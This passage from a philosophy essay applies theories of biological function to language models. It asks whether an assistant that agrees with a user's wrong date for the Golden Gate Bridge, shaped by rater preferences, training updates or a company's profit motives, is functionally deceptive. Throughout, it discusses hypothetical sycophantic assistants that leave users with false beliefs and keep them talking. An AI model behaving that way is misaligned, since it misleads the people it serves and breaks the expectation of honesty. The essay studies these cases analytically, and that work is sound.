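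It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond games. A record of legal Othello moves fixes the position of every disc, so a state that tracks the record correctly also tracks the board correctly. Most text is different because prediction can favour an out-of-date answer, as Williams's example of Poland's capital shows. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore limit the second argument to domains where tracking the world is the most efficient way to predict, and think it most plausible where formal rules constrain the text. They doubt that it works for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, because they see no pressure on CLIP to track anything beyond what the matching requires. A critic could ask whether most of pretraining also lacks that pressure.

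They also suggest that a model can take on a world-involving task during a conversation, without any change to its parameters. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a few colour names with their numerical codes and asked it for the codes of other colours. The right code for cyan depends on what cyan looks like. If taking on a task in this way is enough to give an output a function, then some functions come from no training phase, or at most indirectly from the phase that taught the model to pick up tasks from examples.

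Coelho Mollo and Millière's view is cumulative, at least about content. RT-2, a system that controls a robot, began as a model pretrained on images and text and then received further training on physical tasks. They hold that RT-2 may inherit whatever grounding the earlier model had, and that the physical training adds to it. In SayCan, by contrast, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot but learns nothing from the robot's successes and failures, so its capacity to refer doesn't change. These cases show how natural it is to think that each training phase adds functions without removing earlier ones, though they don't commit Coelho Mollo and Millière to rejecting time limits.

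### Identical weights, different histories

Two thought experiments in the same paper separate a model's history from its weights. In the first, developers train one model through the usual phases. They give a second model random weights and never train it, but by coincidence its weights exactly match those of the trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the second model Swamp LLM and treat it as Millikan treats the accidental double of a person. In their view, its internal states refer to nothing, because when it is created it has no causal links to the world and no history of selection to determine which of its outputs count as successes.

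Swamp LLM's states start without functions, but according to the Swamp LLM argument, even brief fine-tuning would begin to give them some. This creates an odd asymmetry for anyone who sets no time limit on which past training counts, because a little training can then create a function that no amount of further training can end.

In the second case, Lucky Pre-Training, the second model goes through pretraining but no later phase, and its weights again happen to match those of the fully trained model. Whether it has any grounding now depends on whether pretraining alone can ground anything. If it can, the second model has only the grounding that pretraining provides. The states that preference training grounds in the first model are ungrounded in the second, although the weights are the same.

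Suppose that both models are assistants that agree with mistaken users. Each accepts the 1927 date for the bridge, in the same words and equally often. Raters favoured agreement in the first model, so its reply may have the function of leaving a false belief in place. No rater saw the second model's output, so its agreement has the function of predicting text, and the same reply is just an error. On a theory without a time limit, both habits have the pretraining function and the first has an additional one. A theory that counts only recent selection can give the two habits entirely different functions, because a long enough phase of preference training would have ended the older function in the first model but not in the second.

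Both assistants would mislead people at the same rate, so a developer deciding whether to release one of them would be right not to care which it was. But the explanations for their behavior differ. The first model agrees so readily because of the raters, and the developer might avoid the problem next time by instructing them differently. The raters didn't cause the second model's agreement, so new instructions for them would not have changed it.

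### The world, or what people believe about it

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the same kind of theory but reaches a different result. It argues that language models have serious trouble meeting the selection-history condition. It concludes that pretrained features represent statistics of which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs expressed in text and in people's labels for model outputs. "Redirects" suggests that the later phase replaces the earlier content instead of adding to it. If so, the position is closer to the recency view than Coelho Mollo and Millière's is.

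If everyone who labelled the pairs in the Canberra example had believed that Sydney was the capital, the same procedure would have strengthened the states that favoured Sydney. The reward follows what the labellers believe, and it follows the truth only when they are right. One possible reply is that the labellers' beliefs are just an intermediate step between the facts and the reward. A frog's reward for catching a fly also depends on intermediate steps, and we don't conclude that its visual states represent those steps. As with Williams's argument, the strength of this reply depends largely on whether the labellers checked the facts. The reply is most convincing where a program checks the answer to a sum, because nobody's belief is involved.

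In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) grants that training involves real selection, but asks what the model's outputs are tested against. A frog whose eye responds to shadows goes hungry, so the world that trains the frog is also what its visual states are about. A language model's outputs are tested only against text. Even in RLHF, a rater compares a piece of writing with what she believes, and the model receives only a score. The model borrows the rater's connection to the world, much as somebody might draw an accurate map from other maps without visiting the country.

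Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model trained on Earth. The settlers' use of "heavy", "outside" and "storm" shifts as they live with weaker gravity and lethal air. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers wrote. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

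The example proves less than that, because an etiological theorist expects functions to lag behind a changed environment. Cojocariu describes a frog that snaps at a small metal pellet as misrepresenting it, because the frog's visual state has the function of detecting flies. A frog moved to a laboratory full of pellets will keep making the same mistake. Likewise, the model on Mars could be misrepresenting the conditions outside, which only a state with content can do. There is still Cojocariu's other difference between the frog and the model, that a passing fly controls the frog's visual state from moment to moment, while nothing outside the habitat controls the model's. That difference is substantial for a theory of perception, but it's less obvious that a theory of function needs it, since people keep many beliefs about distant places that no longer respond to anything there.

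### From content to the function of outputs

These papers all concern what a model's states or words mean, which is a separate question from what an output is *for*. Two of their results apply directly to the second question. The first is that a brief training phase can set a standard of success even if it adds little ability. The second is that whether a phase has done so depends on the training history and cannot be determined from the weights.

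Their conclusions about content do not carry over so simply to the function of outputs. A state inside the assistant might have the function of carrying the correct date, 1937, while the reply that accepts 1927 has the function of pleasing the user. These functions are compatible because a competent liar needs accurate information too, and a model that had no information about the right date would be less able to agree selectively with people who were wrong. Evidence that training selected internal states for tracking the truth is therefore not evidence that it selected outputs for telling the truth.

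The pretraining argument is especially weak when applied to deception. A model pretrained on swindlers' letters might develop an internal state that tracks what the victims believe, because this helps it predict the next line. By the reasoning about Othello-GPT, that state would have the function of tracking the victims' beliefs. But pretraining would have selected the model's output only for matching existing letters, not for fooling anyone. It could at most supply a mechanism that a later phase might use for deception.

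The situation is reversed with preference training. Because RLHF selects for text that satisfies raters, Cojocariu denies that it connects the model to the world. But raters are part of the world, and a sentence's effect on its reader is the kind of effect that matters for deception. Someone could accept all of Cojocariu's criticism, deny that the assistant's states refer to bridges at all, and still hold that its replies have the function of satisfying people. If the criticism is right, deception may even be more likely, since a habit selected for satisfying raters is less constrained by the truth than one selected for accuracy.

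Grindrod's own proposal gives pretraining another role: through it, a model inherits the functions that words already have among people. The history of those functions is much older than any training phase. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that appeals to this history risk making reference look too thin, like a line that runs from a token back through the training data to a human use and then to an object. Such a line doesn't explain what inside the model lets the inherited reference guide its behaviour. The function of an output raises a similar difficulty. "Yes" has expressed assent for centuries, but that history doesn't explain why a particular assistant so readily says it to people who are wrong.

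### Functions that never lapse

The most damaging objection to a theory without a time limit is that it cannot classify anything as a vestige. The appendix is one example of the problem, and human artefacts provide others. Griffiths mentions Maori pendants shaped like fish hooks, and details of classical stone buildings that builders copied from earlier wooden ones. People kept these forms for decoration long after they had stopped selecting them for their original use. If functions never lapse, the pendant is still for catching fish, and presumably counts as a defective hook. Language, Millikan's main subject, has vestiges too. "Goodbye" began as "God be with you", so the theory implies that it is still for giving a blessing, though few people now use it that way.

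The problem is worse for language models because nearly everything a model does descends from pretraining. On this view, agreement has the function of predicting text, but so do correction, rudeness and refusal. A function shared by every output cannot explain why the assistant produced one output rather than another. The theory also does not distinguish a habit that raters reward every day from one that survives in a tenth of conversations only because an update has not finished removing it.

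A defender could reply that the old functions are real but obsolete, and that we should ignore them for most purposes. We would then need to tell obsolete functions from live ones, and the obvious test is whether selection has favoured the effect recently, which brings back the time limit. The philosopher Mihnea Capraru proposes a different repair. He adds a subordinate clause about contributing to a goal to the etiological theory, partly to allow for functions being lost in evolution. With that clause, the pendant could stop being for fishing without anyone having to specify how recent the selection must be. But the repair gives up the idea that past selection is enough, and pretraining would count only while the effect it favoured still contributed to a goal.

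## The view that past selection plus recent usefulness is enough

A time limit on selection denies functions to vestiges, but it can also deny them to traits that plainly have them. Schwartz thinks that Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths conflated two requirements, that a trait has recently been useful for some effect and that selection has recently favoured it for that effect. A trait can be useful every day even when selection is not acting on it. He therefore requires recent usefulness but allows the selection to have happened at any time in the past.

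### Useful traits that selection leaves alone

Natural selection acts on a trait only if the trait varies, the variation is heritable, and the variation affects survival or reproduction. If no chick in a bird species hatches with worse wings than the others, selection has no variation in wings to act on, however much the species relies on flight. Biologists have seldom checked all three requirements in the wild, so for most traits they do not know whether selection has acted recently.

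Past selection can itself remove the variation. Genes that make an important trait develop reliably despite mutations tend to spread, a process biologists call canalisation. Schwartz cites an experiment in which Stearns and Kawecki disrupted fruit flies' genes at random and found that the traits that mattered most to fitness varied least. If that pattern is general, the missing variation is a systematic problem for modern-history theories, because the traits animals need most would be the most likely to count as having no function.

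Garson has replied that a lack of variation can be a sign of strong selection. Šustar and Brzović (2024), in *Funkcije i evolucija*, discuss his example of neurulation, the process that forms an embryo's spinal cord. It hardly varies among mammals, probably because embryos in which it goes wrong die early. Šustar and Brzović accept the reply for many cases but not all. Land vertebrates all share a four-limbed body plan, perhaps because a mutation that changed a feature formed so early would ruin the rest of the embryo. Selection would remove those embryos too, but not because four limbs are better for moving on land, and a modern-history theory requires selection for the effect it counts as the function.

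Schwartz had already described this second way for a useful trait to persist. Suppose all the birds in a species have feathers of type p1, and a mutation produces some birds with type p2, which are worse for flying. The p2 chicks might die of cold, or fail to get their parents to feed them, before they ever try to fly. Or the p2 feathers might be harmless to a chick, but the same mutation might also malform some other tissue and kill the chick. Either way, p1 feathers persist through maintenance selection, which keeps an existing trait in place by removing worse variants. But their efficiency in flight is not the reason they persist.

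His real example is a gene called Syk. Two research teams thought it was crucial to the development of B cells, which are part of the immune system, and tested this by breeding mice without it. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because Syk also helps to form blood vessels. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for its role in the embryo rather than in the immune system. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the researchers removed the whole gene. A milder mutation might weaken only the immune system and leave the blood vessels intact, and selection could then act on that effect too.

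### Whether a historical theory has to take the risk

Godfrey-Smith anticipated this difficulty. In a passage that Schwartz quotes, he grants that many traits may persist through "various kinds of inertia", in which case many modern-history claims about functions would be false. He adds that "there is no avoiding risks of this sort" if functions are supposed to explain why things are there. Griffiths left it to biologists to find out how common such cases are.

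Schwartz answers that the time limit makes the risk far larger. He also thinks it prevents biologists from using the concept of function to classify traits. They classify an organ as a heart partly by its function. If that function depended on recent selection for pumping blood, they could almost never be confident that anything was a heart. A defender might reply that biologists assume the recent selection, so the theory describes their concept correctly and the mistake is theirs. Schwartz sees no evidence that they assume this. Biologists often discuss whether a trait has persisted without selection, while still talking about functions.

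The point about confidence is weaker for language models, because training records can show whether raters ever had to choose between answers with and without some feature. But the underlying objection is stronger, because the records may show conclusively that raters never had to make that choice.

### The two conditions

On the continuing-usefulness theory, a trait X has the function F if and only if:

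1. At some earlier time, natural selection produced, modified or maintained X because X's doing F contributed to the fitness of individuals with X.
2. X's doing F has recently made an important contribution to the survival and reproduction of organisms with X.

On this view, flight is a function of feathers even if they first spread as insulation and have not varied for a long time. Feathers are light for their strength, and microscopic hooks link them into a surface that gives lift. Schwartz thinks no reasonable biologist could attribute all of this to luck, so selection must have favoured feathers for flight at some point, and birds still fly with them. The eyes of naked mole rats were once selected for seeing but have not recently been useful for it, so seeing is not their function. Heartbeats have recently been useful to doctors, but selection never favoured hearts for that use.

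Critics asked how a trait can "contribute" to fitness when selection is not maintaining it. Schwartz replies that contributing just means playing a causal part in an animal's capacity to survive and reproduce. This is function in Cummins's sense, which Godfrey-Smith and Millikan accept. The first condition, past selection, then determines which of a trait's many useful effects are its functions.

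He concedes that the theory depends on first dividing the animal into traits. Sometimes one can describe the same change either as a modification of an old structure or as the addition of a new one, and which structure has the function depends on the description chosen. He expects few such cases in anatomy. They may be common in language models, since an update that leaves an assistant agreeing with users only about obscure subjects could have narrowed an old habit or created a new one.

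### Doing without selection

Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, goes further and drops the requirement of selection. On his "weak" etiological theory, a hereditary trait has the function F if earlier instances of it contributed to their bearers' fitness by doing F, and so helped the trait to be passed on, even if it never competed with a rival trait. A diseased kidney still has the function of filtering waste because ancestral kidneys filtered waste, which helped their bearers have offspring.

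His evidence is that field studies have found selection for many traits of bodily form, but for few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones. The most likely reason is that biochemical traits vary less, and it would be odd to conclude that most of an animal's biochemistry has no function. Buller also points out that selection can favour a complex trait over rivals that share one of its parts. Selection did not then favour the shared part, but the trait could not have worked without it.

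This theory might count too many effects as functions. A flying fish's weight brings it back to the water, where it can breathe, but nobody thinks this is the function of its weight. Buller excludes this case by allowing functions only for traits that *could* vary genetically, and no mutation could make a fish weightless.

Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, argues that function requires selection over actual competitors. If it were enough that a thing's effects had helped its line to continue, she argues, every stage of any cyclical process would have a function. Rain fills lakes, lakes evaporate into clouds, and clouds produce more rain, so each would have the function of keeping the cycle going. Buller can answer that only systems with fitness and heredity count, which rules out the weather. This reply is harder to apply to language models, because it is not obvious what their fitness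 would be.

### Grammatical English

An assistant's grammar is much like the invariant feathers. During pretraining, ungrammatical continuations competed with grammatical ones at every token. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports that models learn from English text which constructions its writers avoid. A learner who keeps meeting "explain the problem to me" where "explain me the problem" might have been expected can infer that the second is wrong without anyone marking it as an error. When the researchers changed the relevant pattern in data for further training, the models' habits shifted as predicted. Later training can therefore alter a model's grammar if the relevant patterns in the data are different.

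Preference training seldom selects for grammatical English. Williams describes raters who score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. Nearly all the answers they see are presumably grammatical already, so grammar cannot explain why they prefer one to another, and a feature that every answer shares is not reinforced. Under Godfrey-Smith's definition, grammatical English would have no function if this phase lasted long enough. Griffiths can avoid that result because his significant period is longer when variants are rare, so it may reach back into pretraining.

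The continuing-usefulness theory gives the sensible answer less directly than it seems to, because its two conditions, past selection and recent usefulness, concern the same effect F. Pretraining favoured grammatical English for matching a text, and nobody was reading the output. Grammar is still useful, since raters would hardly reward a reply they could not read, but it is useful because it helps them understand the answer, and pretraining never selected for that effect.

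Millikan remarks that most traits have a series of functions, from immediate to more remote, each helping to bring about the next. The immediate effect of the model's grammar is that its words fit together as English speakers' words do. That effect lowered the loss in pretraining and makes answers readable now, so it meets both conditions. Being understood is a more remote effect, and it becomes a function only if some phase selected for it. Early preference training may have selected for it, if raters saw a few garbled replies and rejected them. One such episode could be enough, because Schwartz sets no limit on how long ago the selection happened.

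The same distinction matters for deception. When a model agrees with a mistaken user, the immediate effect is that it goes along with what the user said, and a more remote effect is that the user keeps a false belief. Pretraining could have selected for the first effect without selecting for the second.

### What counts as useful for a model's output

The second condition refers to survival and reproduction, but a chatbot does neither in the biological sense, so the condition needs a substitute for them. The substitute could be the reward an output earns in training, its contribution to the developers' decision to keep a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), or its value when people use the released model. These can lead to different conclusions about the same reply.

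The assistant gives the reply about the bridge after the update that penalised agreement with false claims. If the earlier raters favoured agreement partly because it left their false beliefs in place, the reply meets the first condition for that effect.

If usefulness means reward, agreeing with false claims stopped being useful with the update, because it lost reward in the most recent training. The remaining agreement is then a vestige, and the reply is an error, not a deception. This reading is close to the view that only recent selection counts, because reward also drives selection in training. The two views differ mainly where all the answers earn the same reward, as they do for grammar. This reading also has an odd result when a model stays in service for years without further training. Its outputs no longer earn reward, so their "recent" usefulness would date from the last day of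 training.

Keeping a checkpoint is closer to what Schwartz wrote. A checkpoint carries a disposition somewhat as an animal carries a trait, and developers copy it onto many machines and build later models from it. The developers might release the updated assistant only if at least 80% of test users are satisfied. If it scores 81% but would have scored 79% without its leftover agreement, then agreement helped it survive, even though there was no rival checkpoint to select it over. If the extra users were satisfied because they never found out that they were wrong, leaving false beliefs in place is still a function of agreement, and the reply is functionally deceptive. If the release had depended on a programming test instead, agreement would have contributed nothing to the checkpoint's survival and would be a vestige.

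Usefulness after release could revive a function that neither the update nor the release test supported. Users who are told they are right may come back more often, but this depends on the product. In a companionship app, agreement may keep customers. At a newspaper's picture desk, agreeing with a wrong date in a caption leads to a printed correction and perhaps a cancelled subscription to the assistant. The same reply from identical copies of the model would then be deceptive in the app and a vestige at the newspaper. Griffiths allows a trait to be a vestige in only one of two populations, but those populations have different histories of selection, whereas these copies share all of their training.

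Biology cannot settle which of these is right. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that fitness has no counterpart in culture, and that a theory of what artifacts are for should start from how people reproduce and use them. That favours checkpoints and use over reward. Schwartz (2004), in *An Alternative to Conceptual Analysis in the Function Debate*, also holds that artifacts need their own theory. He came to see definitions of function as proposals for how to speak, which we should judge by how useful they are. Reward is probably the most informative measure for explaining what a training run did to a habit, and developers already record it. But it seems strange to ignore whether misleading users is still useful when asking whether a released assistant deceives them. Anyone who applies the theory has to say which kind of usefulness they chose, because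 a verdict of "deceptive" means little without that.

### Useful to the developer, but selected for something else

Selection clearly shaped sea turtles' rear flippers for swimming. Females also dig nests with them, and the eggs depend on it. But there may never have been turtles that inherited flippers that were worse at digging, and if so, selection has never favoured the flippers for digging. On the continuing-usefulness theory, digging is then not their function, even though the species needs it.

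Suppose that raters preferred an assistant's answers when they closed with an offer, such as "Would you like a shorter version?", because the offers seemed considerate. After release, the developer, which charges by the message, finds that the offers also keep conversations going. Seeming considerate can be a function of the offers, provided that users still appreciate them. The developer's profit is only a lucky benefit, because no phase of training favoured the offers for keeping people talking. If the developer then trains a new version and rejects candidates that make fewer offers because they bring in less money, the first condition is met and keeping people talking becomes a second function.

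On Buller's theory, if the longer conversations paid for a successor built from the same checkpoint, and the successor inherited the habit, its offers would already have the function of keeping people talking. Nobody would need to have noticed the effect. Buller would likewise say that flippers are for digging. Millikan once extended her own theory to cover the flippers, but Schwartz reports that she later withdrew the extension, which had the same trouble with the flying fish's weight. Schwartz searched the biological literature for a usage that would decide the case, found none, and concluded that there may be no fact of the matter about whether flippers have digging as a function in the same sense as swimming.

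The disagreement matters more when the useful effect is a false belief. Suppose this time that the raters all knew the bridge's date and rewarded agreement only because it was courteous. Users of the released assistant do not know the date, and the company profits because they leave pleased and uncorrected. On the continuing-usefulness theory, the reply is not functionally deceptive, because nothing selected agreement for leaving people misinformed. On Buller's theory, the same habit in a successor model could be functionally deceptive if the profits helped produce that successor.

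Buller's theory seems too broad, because it would count nearly every inherited effect that helped a model sell as one of its functions, including effects that any usable model would have had. Millikan excludes those effects by requiring real competitors that lacked them. The drawback of her requirement is that an assistant can mislead people profitably for years before misleading them becomes a function of its answers. Buller's theory avoids this problem, and a company should not escape the charge that its assistant's answers function to mislead merely because it never compared the assistant with a more honest one.

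## The view that use, not training, gives outputs their function

An assistant's answers might also get their function from the purposes of the people who build and run it, without any selection. Many tools get their functions this way. If someone uses a brick to hold a door open, that is the brick's function, whatever the brickmaker intended. The handbook chapter *Technological Artifacts in Philosophy* cites Neander for the view that an artifact's functions are the purposes for which people make or choose it. She explains biological functions by natural selection instead, so someone can accept an etiological theory for hearts without accepting one for chatbots.

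In the conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Williams (2026) argues that philosophers have carried etiological functions over from biology to AI without enough justification. Williams's own earlier argument about the Polish capital relied on a historical account of success. The new argument starts from the fact that AI systems are artifacts, which people produce, deploy and use for their own ends. It concerns what a model's internal states represent, so extending it to the function of replies takes extra steps.

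### What people deploy a system to do

On Williams's definition, a system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is one of the chatbot's functions, even if training only rewarded it for predicting the next token. The definition applies whether or not training counts as a kind of selection.

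It is harder to see how the parts of a chatbot could get functions from anyone's purposes. A watchmaker places each gear for a reason, but a neural network's internal workings emerge during training. According to Williams, Hurshman (2024) argues in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* that the components of such networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

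Williams replies that intentions can give a component a function indirectly. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to one of the system's deployment functions by doing F, even if nobody knows it does. Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the plates helped it do so. Williams therefore thinks the minerals had the function of forming them.

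This is a good answer to Hurshman's point about ignorance, but it does less to show that history is irrelevant. Roman builders presumably repeated the recipes that lasted, so an etiological theorist can say that their choices selected the minerals for forming plates. The two theories disagree only about the first batch. Suppose its builder wanted a durable pier but added volcanic ash just for the colour. On Williams's definition, the ash in that batch already had the function of making the concrete durable. Godfrey-Smith would see the durability as a lucky benefit, like flies ending up the right size for the climate.

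### Malfunction without selection

In Cummins's sense, a part's function is what it contributes to the abilities of a larger system. This is also called causal-role function, and it requires neither selection nor anyone's purposes. The idea suits neural networks well, since researchers can study what a component does without knowing how training produced it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) recommends breaking a network into components to understand what each one contributes.

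Critics usually object that causal-role functions leave no room for malfunction. Cummins held that giving a part a function means, among other things, crediting it with a capacity, so Millikan's point about the heart that cannot pump counts against his theory. Williams claims that deployment functions avoid this problem because people's purposes set a real standard for the system. On this view, a component that does not make its usual contribution is malfunctioning, rather than just playing a different causal role. If its function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so, it misrepresents that thing.

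The problem returns for components, however. On Williams's definition, a component has the function of doing F if it *contributes* by doing F. A broken component does not, so the definition, taken literally, implies that it has no function to fail at. The natural repair is to base a component's function on what components of its type generally do. Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Carl Craver have suggested much the same repair for causal roles, where a part malfunctions if it cannot do what other parts of its type typically do.

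Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that this repair reintroduces history. If everyone's heart seized up at once, no heart would be doing worse than is typical at that moment, so none would count as malfunctioning by current statistics. Christopher Boorse, who defines a trait's function as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction, faced the same objection and responded by measuring what is typical over a long period that includes the past, perhaps millennia. Garson thinks causal-role theorists will have to do the same, and that their theory will then be historical too.

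Garson makes a similar case against John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, who define a function as a propensity to increase fitness in a creature's natural habitat. They accept that if the habitat changes suddenly, "natural habitat" still refers to the old one for a while. When the Arctic ice melts, a polar bear's fur is still for living on ice, and Garson suspects this is because the species recently thrived there. He admits that a theory could leave out history, for instance by counting every effect of a trait as a function, but such a theory could not distinguish functions from accidents or allow for malfunction.

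Faults that affect every member of a kind are rare in animals but normal in software. All copies of a released model share the same parameters, so an update that damages the component for recalling dates damages it in every copy. The only working versions left for comparison predate the update. A developer would call the component broken because it used to work, which appeals to history but not to selection.

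Garson's conclusion allows this. He proposes asking whether a theory treats a function as a causal explanation of why the trait exists, instead of dividing theories into historical and ahistorical ones. Williams can use a component's past performance as the standard without treating its function as that kind of explanation. Williams claims only that a component's functions are independent of how the system was *trained*, which is a different kind of history from a record of its performance in use.

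Another way to define malfunction appeals to what people want. Stroking an infant's palm can make its chin twitch, which is an accident of how the brain is wired. Doctors use the reflex to check brain development. Valerie Hardcastle holds that this use gives the reflex the function of indicating that development, and that the reflex malfunctions if it cannot do so. This is close to a deployment function for a body part. Garson objects that his hands are not defective for lacking retractable claws, even though he would like to have them. To call them defective, we would at least need a reasonable expectation that hands have claws, and he thinks such an expectation can come only from what hands usually do.

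Garson is discussing biological traits, and the objection is weaker for artifacts. A bridge that collapses on its opening day has malfunctioned even if nobody ever built another like it, because engineers had calculated that it would stand. Developers can calculate much less about a language model in advance, and they base their expectations mostly on how it has behaved in tests. The objection does show that the wording "use it to do X" is too broad. Under that wording, if a gambler uses a chatbot to pick winning lottery numbers, then picking them is one of its functions, and it malfunctions whenever its numbers lose.

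### What researchers want to explain

Etiological theories also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for example, holds that the optimisation in training creates a clear difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of a goal. Williams prefers deployment functions because of a third requirement, explanatory relevance.

The argument is about mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe this field as trying to explain how neural networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms. Researchers in the field say that internal states represent things to help them predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. Williams thinks these aims mostly concern how a component helps with the tasks people now use the model for, though training may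 have kept the component for some other role.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory in Millikan's tradition to one method of producing word embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to encode words. It concludes that these embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear, which can be far from what users care about. Someone who relies on a model for advice about grapefruit and medicines, for example, would rather know whether the model's states carry information about grapefruit.

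On the deployment view, identical models also have the same functions if people use them in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) asks whether a state needs the right historical origin to represent anything, or whether learning, design and its role in a system can be enough. On Williams's view, Swamp LLM, whose untrained weights match a trained model's by coincidence, would acquire functions as soon as people used it. The developer who did not care which of two identical assistants to release would then be right that they have the same functions as well as the same effects.

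But training history is highly relevant to one of the aims on Williams's list, predicting failures. If raters rewarded agreement whenever they could not check a claim, a developer can predict that the assistant will give in most easily on obscure subjects. A developer who knows only that the company deployed the assistant to answer factual questions can identify which replies would be failures, but not where to look for them or how to avoid them in the next model. Even if researchers who study individual components seldom need to mention training, those who study why assistants agree with people can hardly leave it out.

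### The wrong date as a malfunction

The reply about the Golden Gate Bridge is, at least at first, a simple case for this view. If the company deployed the assistant to answer factual questions, then an assistant that accepts 1927 as the opening date has malfunctioned, whether or not raters enjoyed being agreed with or the last update had nearly removed the habit. Someone who holds that agreement is for winning approval has to say that the reply fulfilled its function if it pleased the user. The user would probably agree with Williams, because the reply left them with a wrong caption.

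The function of the disposition behind the reply is less clear. Agreeing with users who are right helps the assistant answer questions correctly, so the broad tendency to agree with confident speakers could have the function of confirming true claims, and it would fail at that function here. The narrower tendency to agree with confident speakers who are *wrong* contributes nothing to answering factual questions. On Williams's definition it therefore has no function and cannot malfunction, though the assistant as a whole still malfunctions. The definition was also written for components inside a network, and a disposition counts as one only on a loose reading. It may be safer to apply the definition to whatever parts of the network produce the agreement.

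### Deception that nobody wanted

A malfunction alone is not deception, because Artiga and Paternotte's definition requires the function of causing misinformation. If the developers, the company and the users all want only correct answers, the assistant has no such function, and the reply about the bridge is an error, like the capuchin's mistaken alarm.

Suppose instead that a swindler takes a model that has only been pretrained and uses it to write letters from an imaginary bank. Nothing in its training favoured misleading readers. On the deployment view, the letters have the function of misleading readers from the first one onwards, because that is what the swindler uses the model for. This is plainly the right result, and training history alone would not give it.

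Both cases might suggest that, on the deployment view, deception occurs only where some person intends it. Functional deception would then be ordinary human deception carried out with a model, and the concept would lose much of its point, which was to explain deception without appealing to intentions. The view would also fail to cover deception by fireflies, since nobody deploys them.

The definition for components also allows functions that nobody intended. Suppose the company's purpose is for users to leave satisfied, and nobody there has thought about false beliefs. Users who find out they were wrong leave less satisfied, so agreeing with users serves the company's purpose partly by leaving false beliefs in place. By the reasoning about Roman concrete, leaving those beliefs in place is one of the functions of agreement, even though nobody wanted anyone misled or noticed it happening. On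 this view, the reply about the bridge can therefore be deceptive without any deceiver, provided that the false belief serves a purpose somebody has.

The company could test whether it serves that purpose. Users may just like the friendly tone and be equally happy with a friendly correction, in which case the false belief contributes nothing. The company could show half of its users the right date shortly after an agreeable reply and compare their satisfaction with that of the other half. Lower satisfaction among those shown the date would suggest that the false belief had been helping, although some users may dislike being interrupted. Running this test on current users is usually easier than finding out what influenced the raters in a training run that ended a year ago.

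The problem of the ash in the concrete recurs here. A single random error that happens to please a user contributes to satisfaction by leaving the user misinformed, but it seems wrong to call the error deceptive for that reason. Williams could require the contribution to be regular. Whether a reply counts as deceptive would then depend on how similar replies had worked out before, much as Garson would predict.

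### When purposes conflict

Williams's definition mentions designing, deploying and using a system, without giving priority to any of them. The people who do these things often want different results. Say a developer designs a model to give accurate answers, and a companionship app licenses it to keep subscribers talking. A subscriber then uses it to check the date in a photo caption. If the assistant accepts the incorrect date, 1927, it fails at what the developer designed it for and what the subscriber is using it for, but it may still keep the subscriber talking, as the app intended.

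One could say that functions are always relative to somebody's purpose. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of a simple thermostat, in which a bent metal strip has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there to do that. If we use the thermostat for something else, the strip seems to lose that function, so it represents temperature only *for us*. Similarly, the reply about the bridge could be a fault relative to the subscriber's purpose and a deception relative to the app's. Both can be true, because a reply can have the function of misleading and also fail at another function.

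If use gives outputs their functions, each function would have to belong to a particular use of the model. Otherwise, one person who used the model to invent false captions as a prank would give it the function of misleading everyone else who consulted it.

The alternative is to give one party's purposes priority. If only the user's purposes counted, an assistant could almost never deceive its user, because users rarely want to be misled. Giving priority to the developer's purposes would excuse the app, even though the false belief serves the app's purpose. It is probably best to judge malfunction by what users could reasonably expect, and deception by the purposes of whoever deployed the assistant.

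On Williams's definition, those purposes are what people actually deploy the assistant to do, which may differ from what they advertise. If a company advertises accuracy but pays its product team according to how long conversations last, the team's targets are better evidence of its purposes than the advertisement. Purposes can also change much faster than models. If the company sincerely stopped caring about the length of conversations and wanted only accurate answers, the same reply from the same weights would immediately go from deceptive to merely wrong, even if just as many users still came away with the wrong date.

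## When a later training phase selects an output

Anyone who thinks an assistant's functions come from its owners' purposes can ignore its training, but etiological theorists have to consider it. Their verdicts all assume that training a model is a kind of selection. If it isn't, no phase of training gave the reply about the Golden Gate Bridge a function. If only some kinds of training are selection, we can rule out some phases before deciding what counts as recent.

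*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* loosely compares weight configurations that reduce prediction error to biological traits that increase fitness, since both are more likely to persist. But a training run normally has only one weight configuration at a time, and each update overwrites the old values rather than choosing between rival sets. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, points out that without variation there are no alternatives to select between. To apply selection to language models, then, one has to identify what varies.

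### Selection without offspring

Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) gives the full version of the theory that does not require copying. On this theory, a function of a trait is any activity that led the trait to reproduce more than its rivals in a population, or just to outlast them.

Garson's main example is synapses, the connections between neurons, which don't reproduce but can displace each other. In the 1960s, Wiesel and Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye, and over the next few months most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to both. The active synapses must therefore have displaced the idle ones. Garson concludes that a surviving synapse has the function of doing whatever led it to survive, which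 here was carrying visual information to the rest of the brain.

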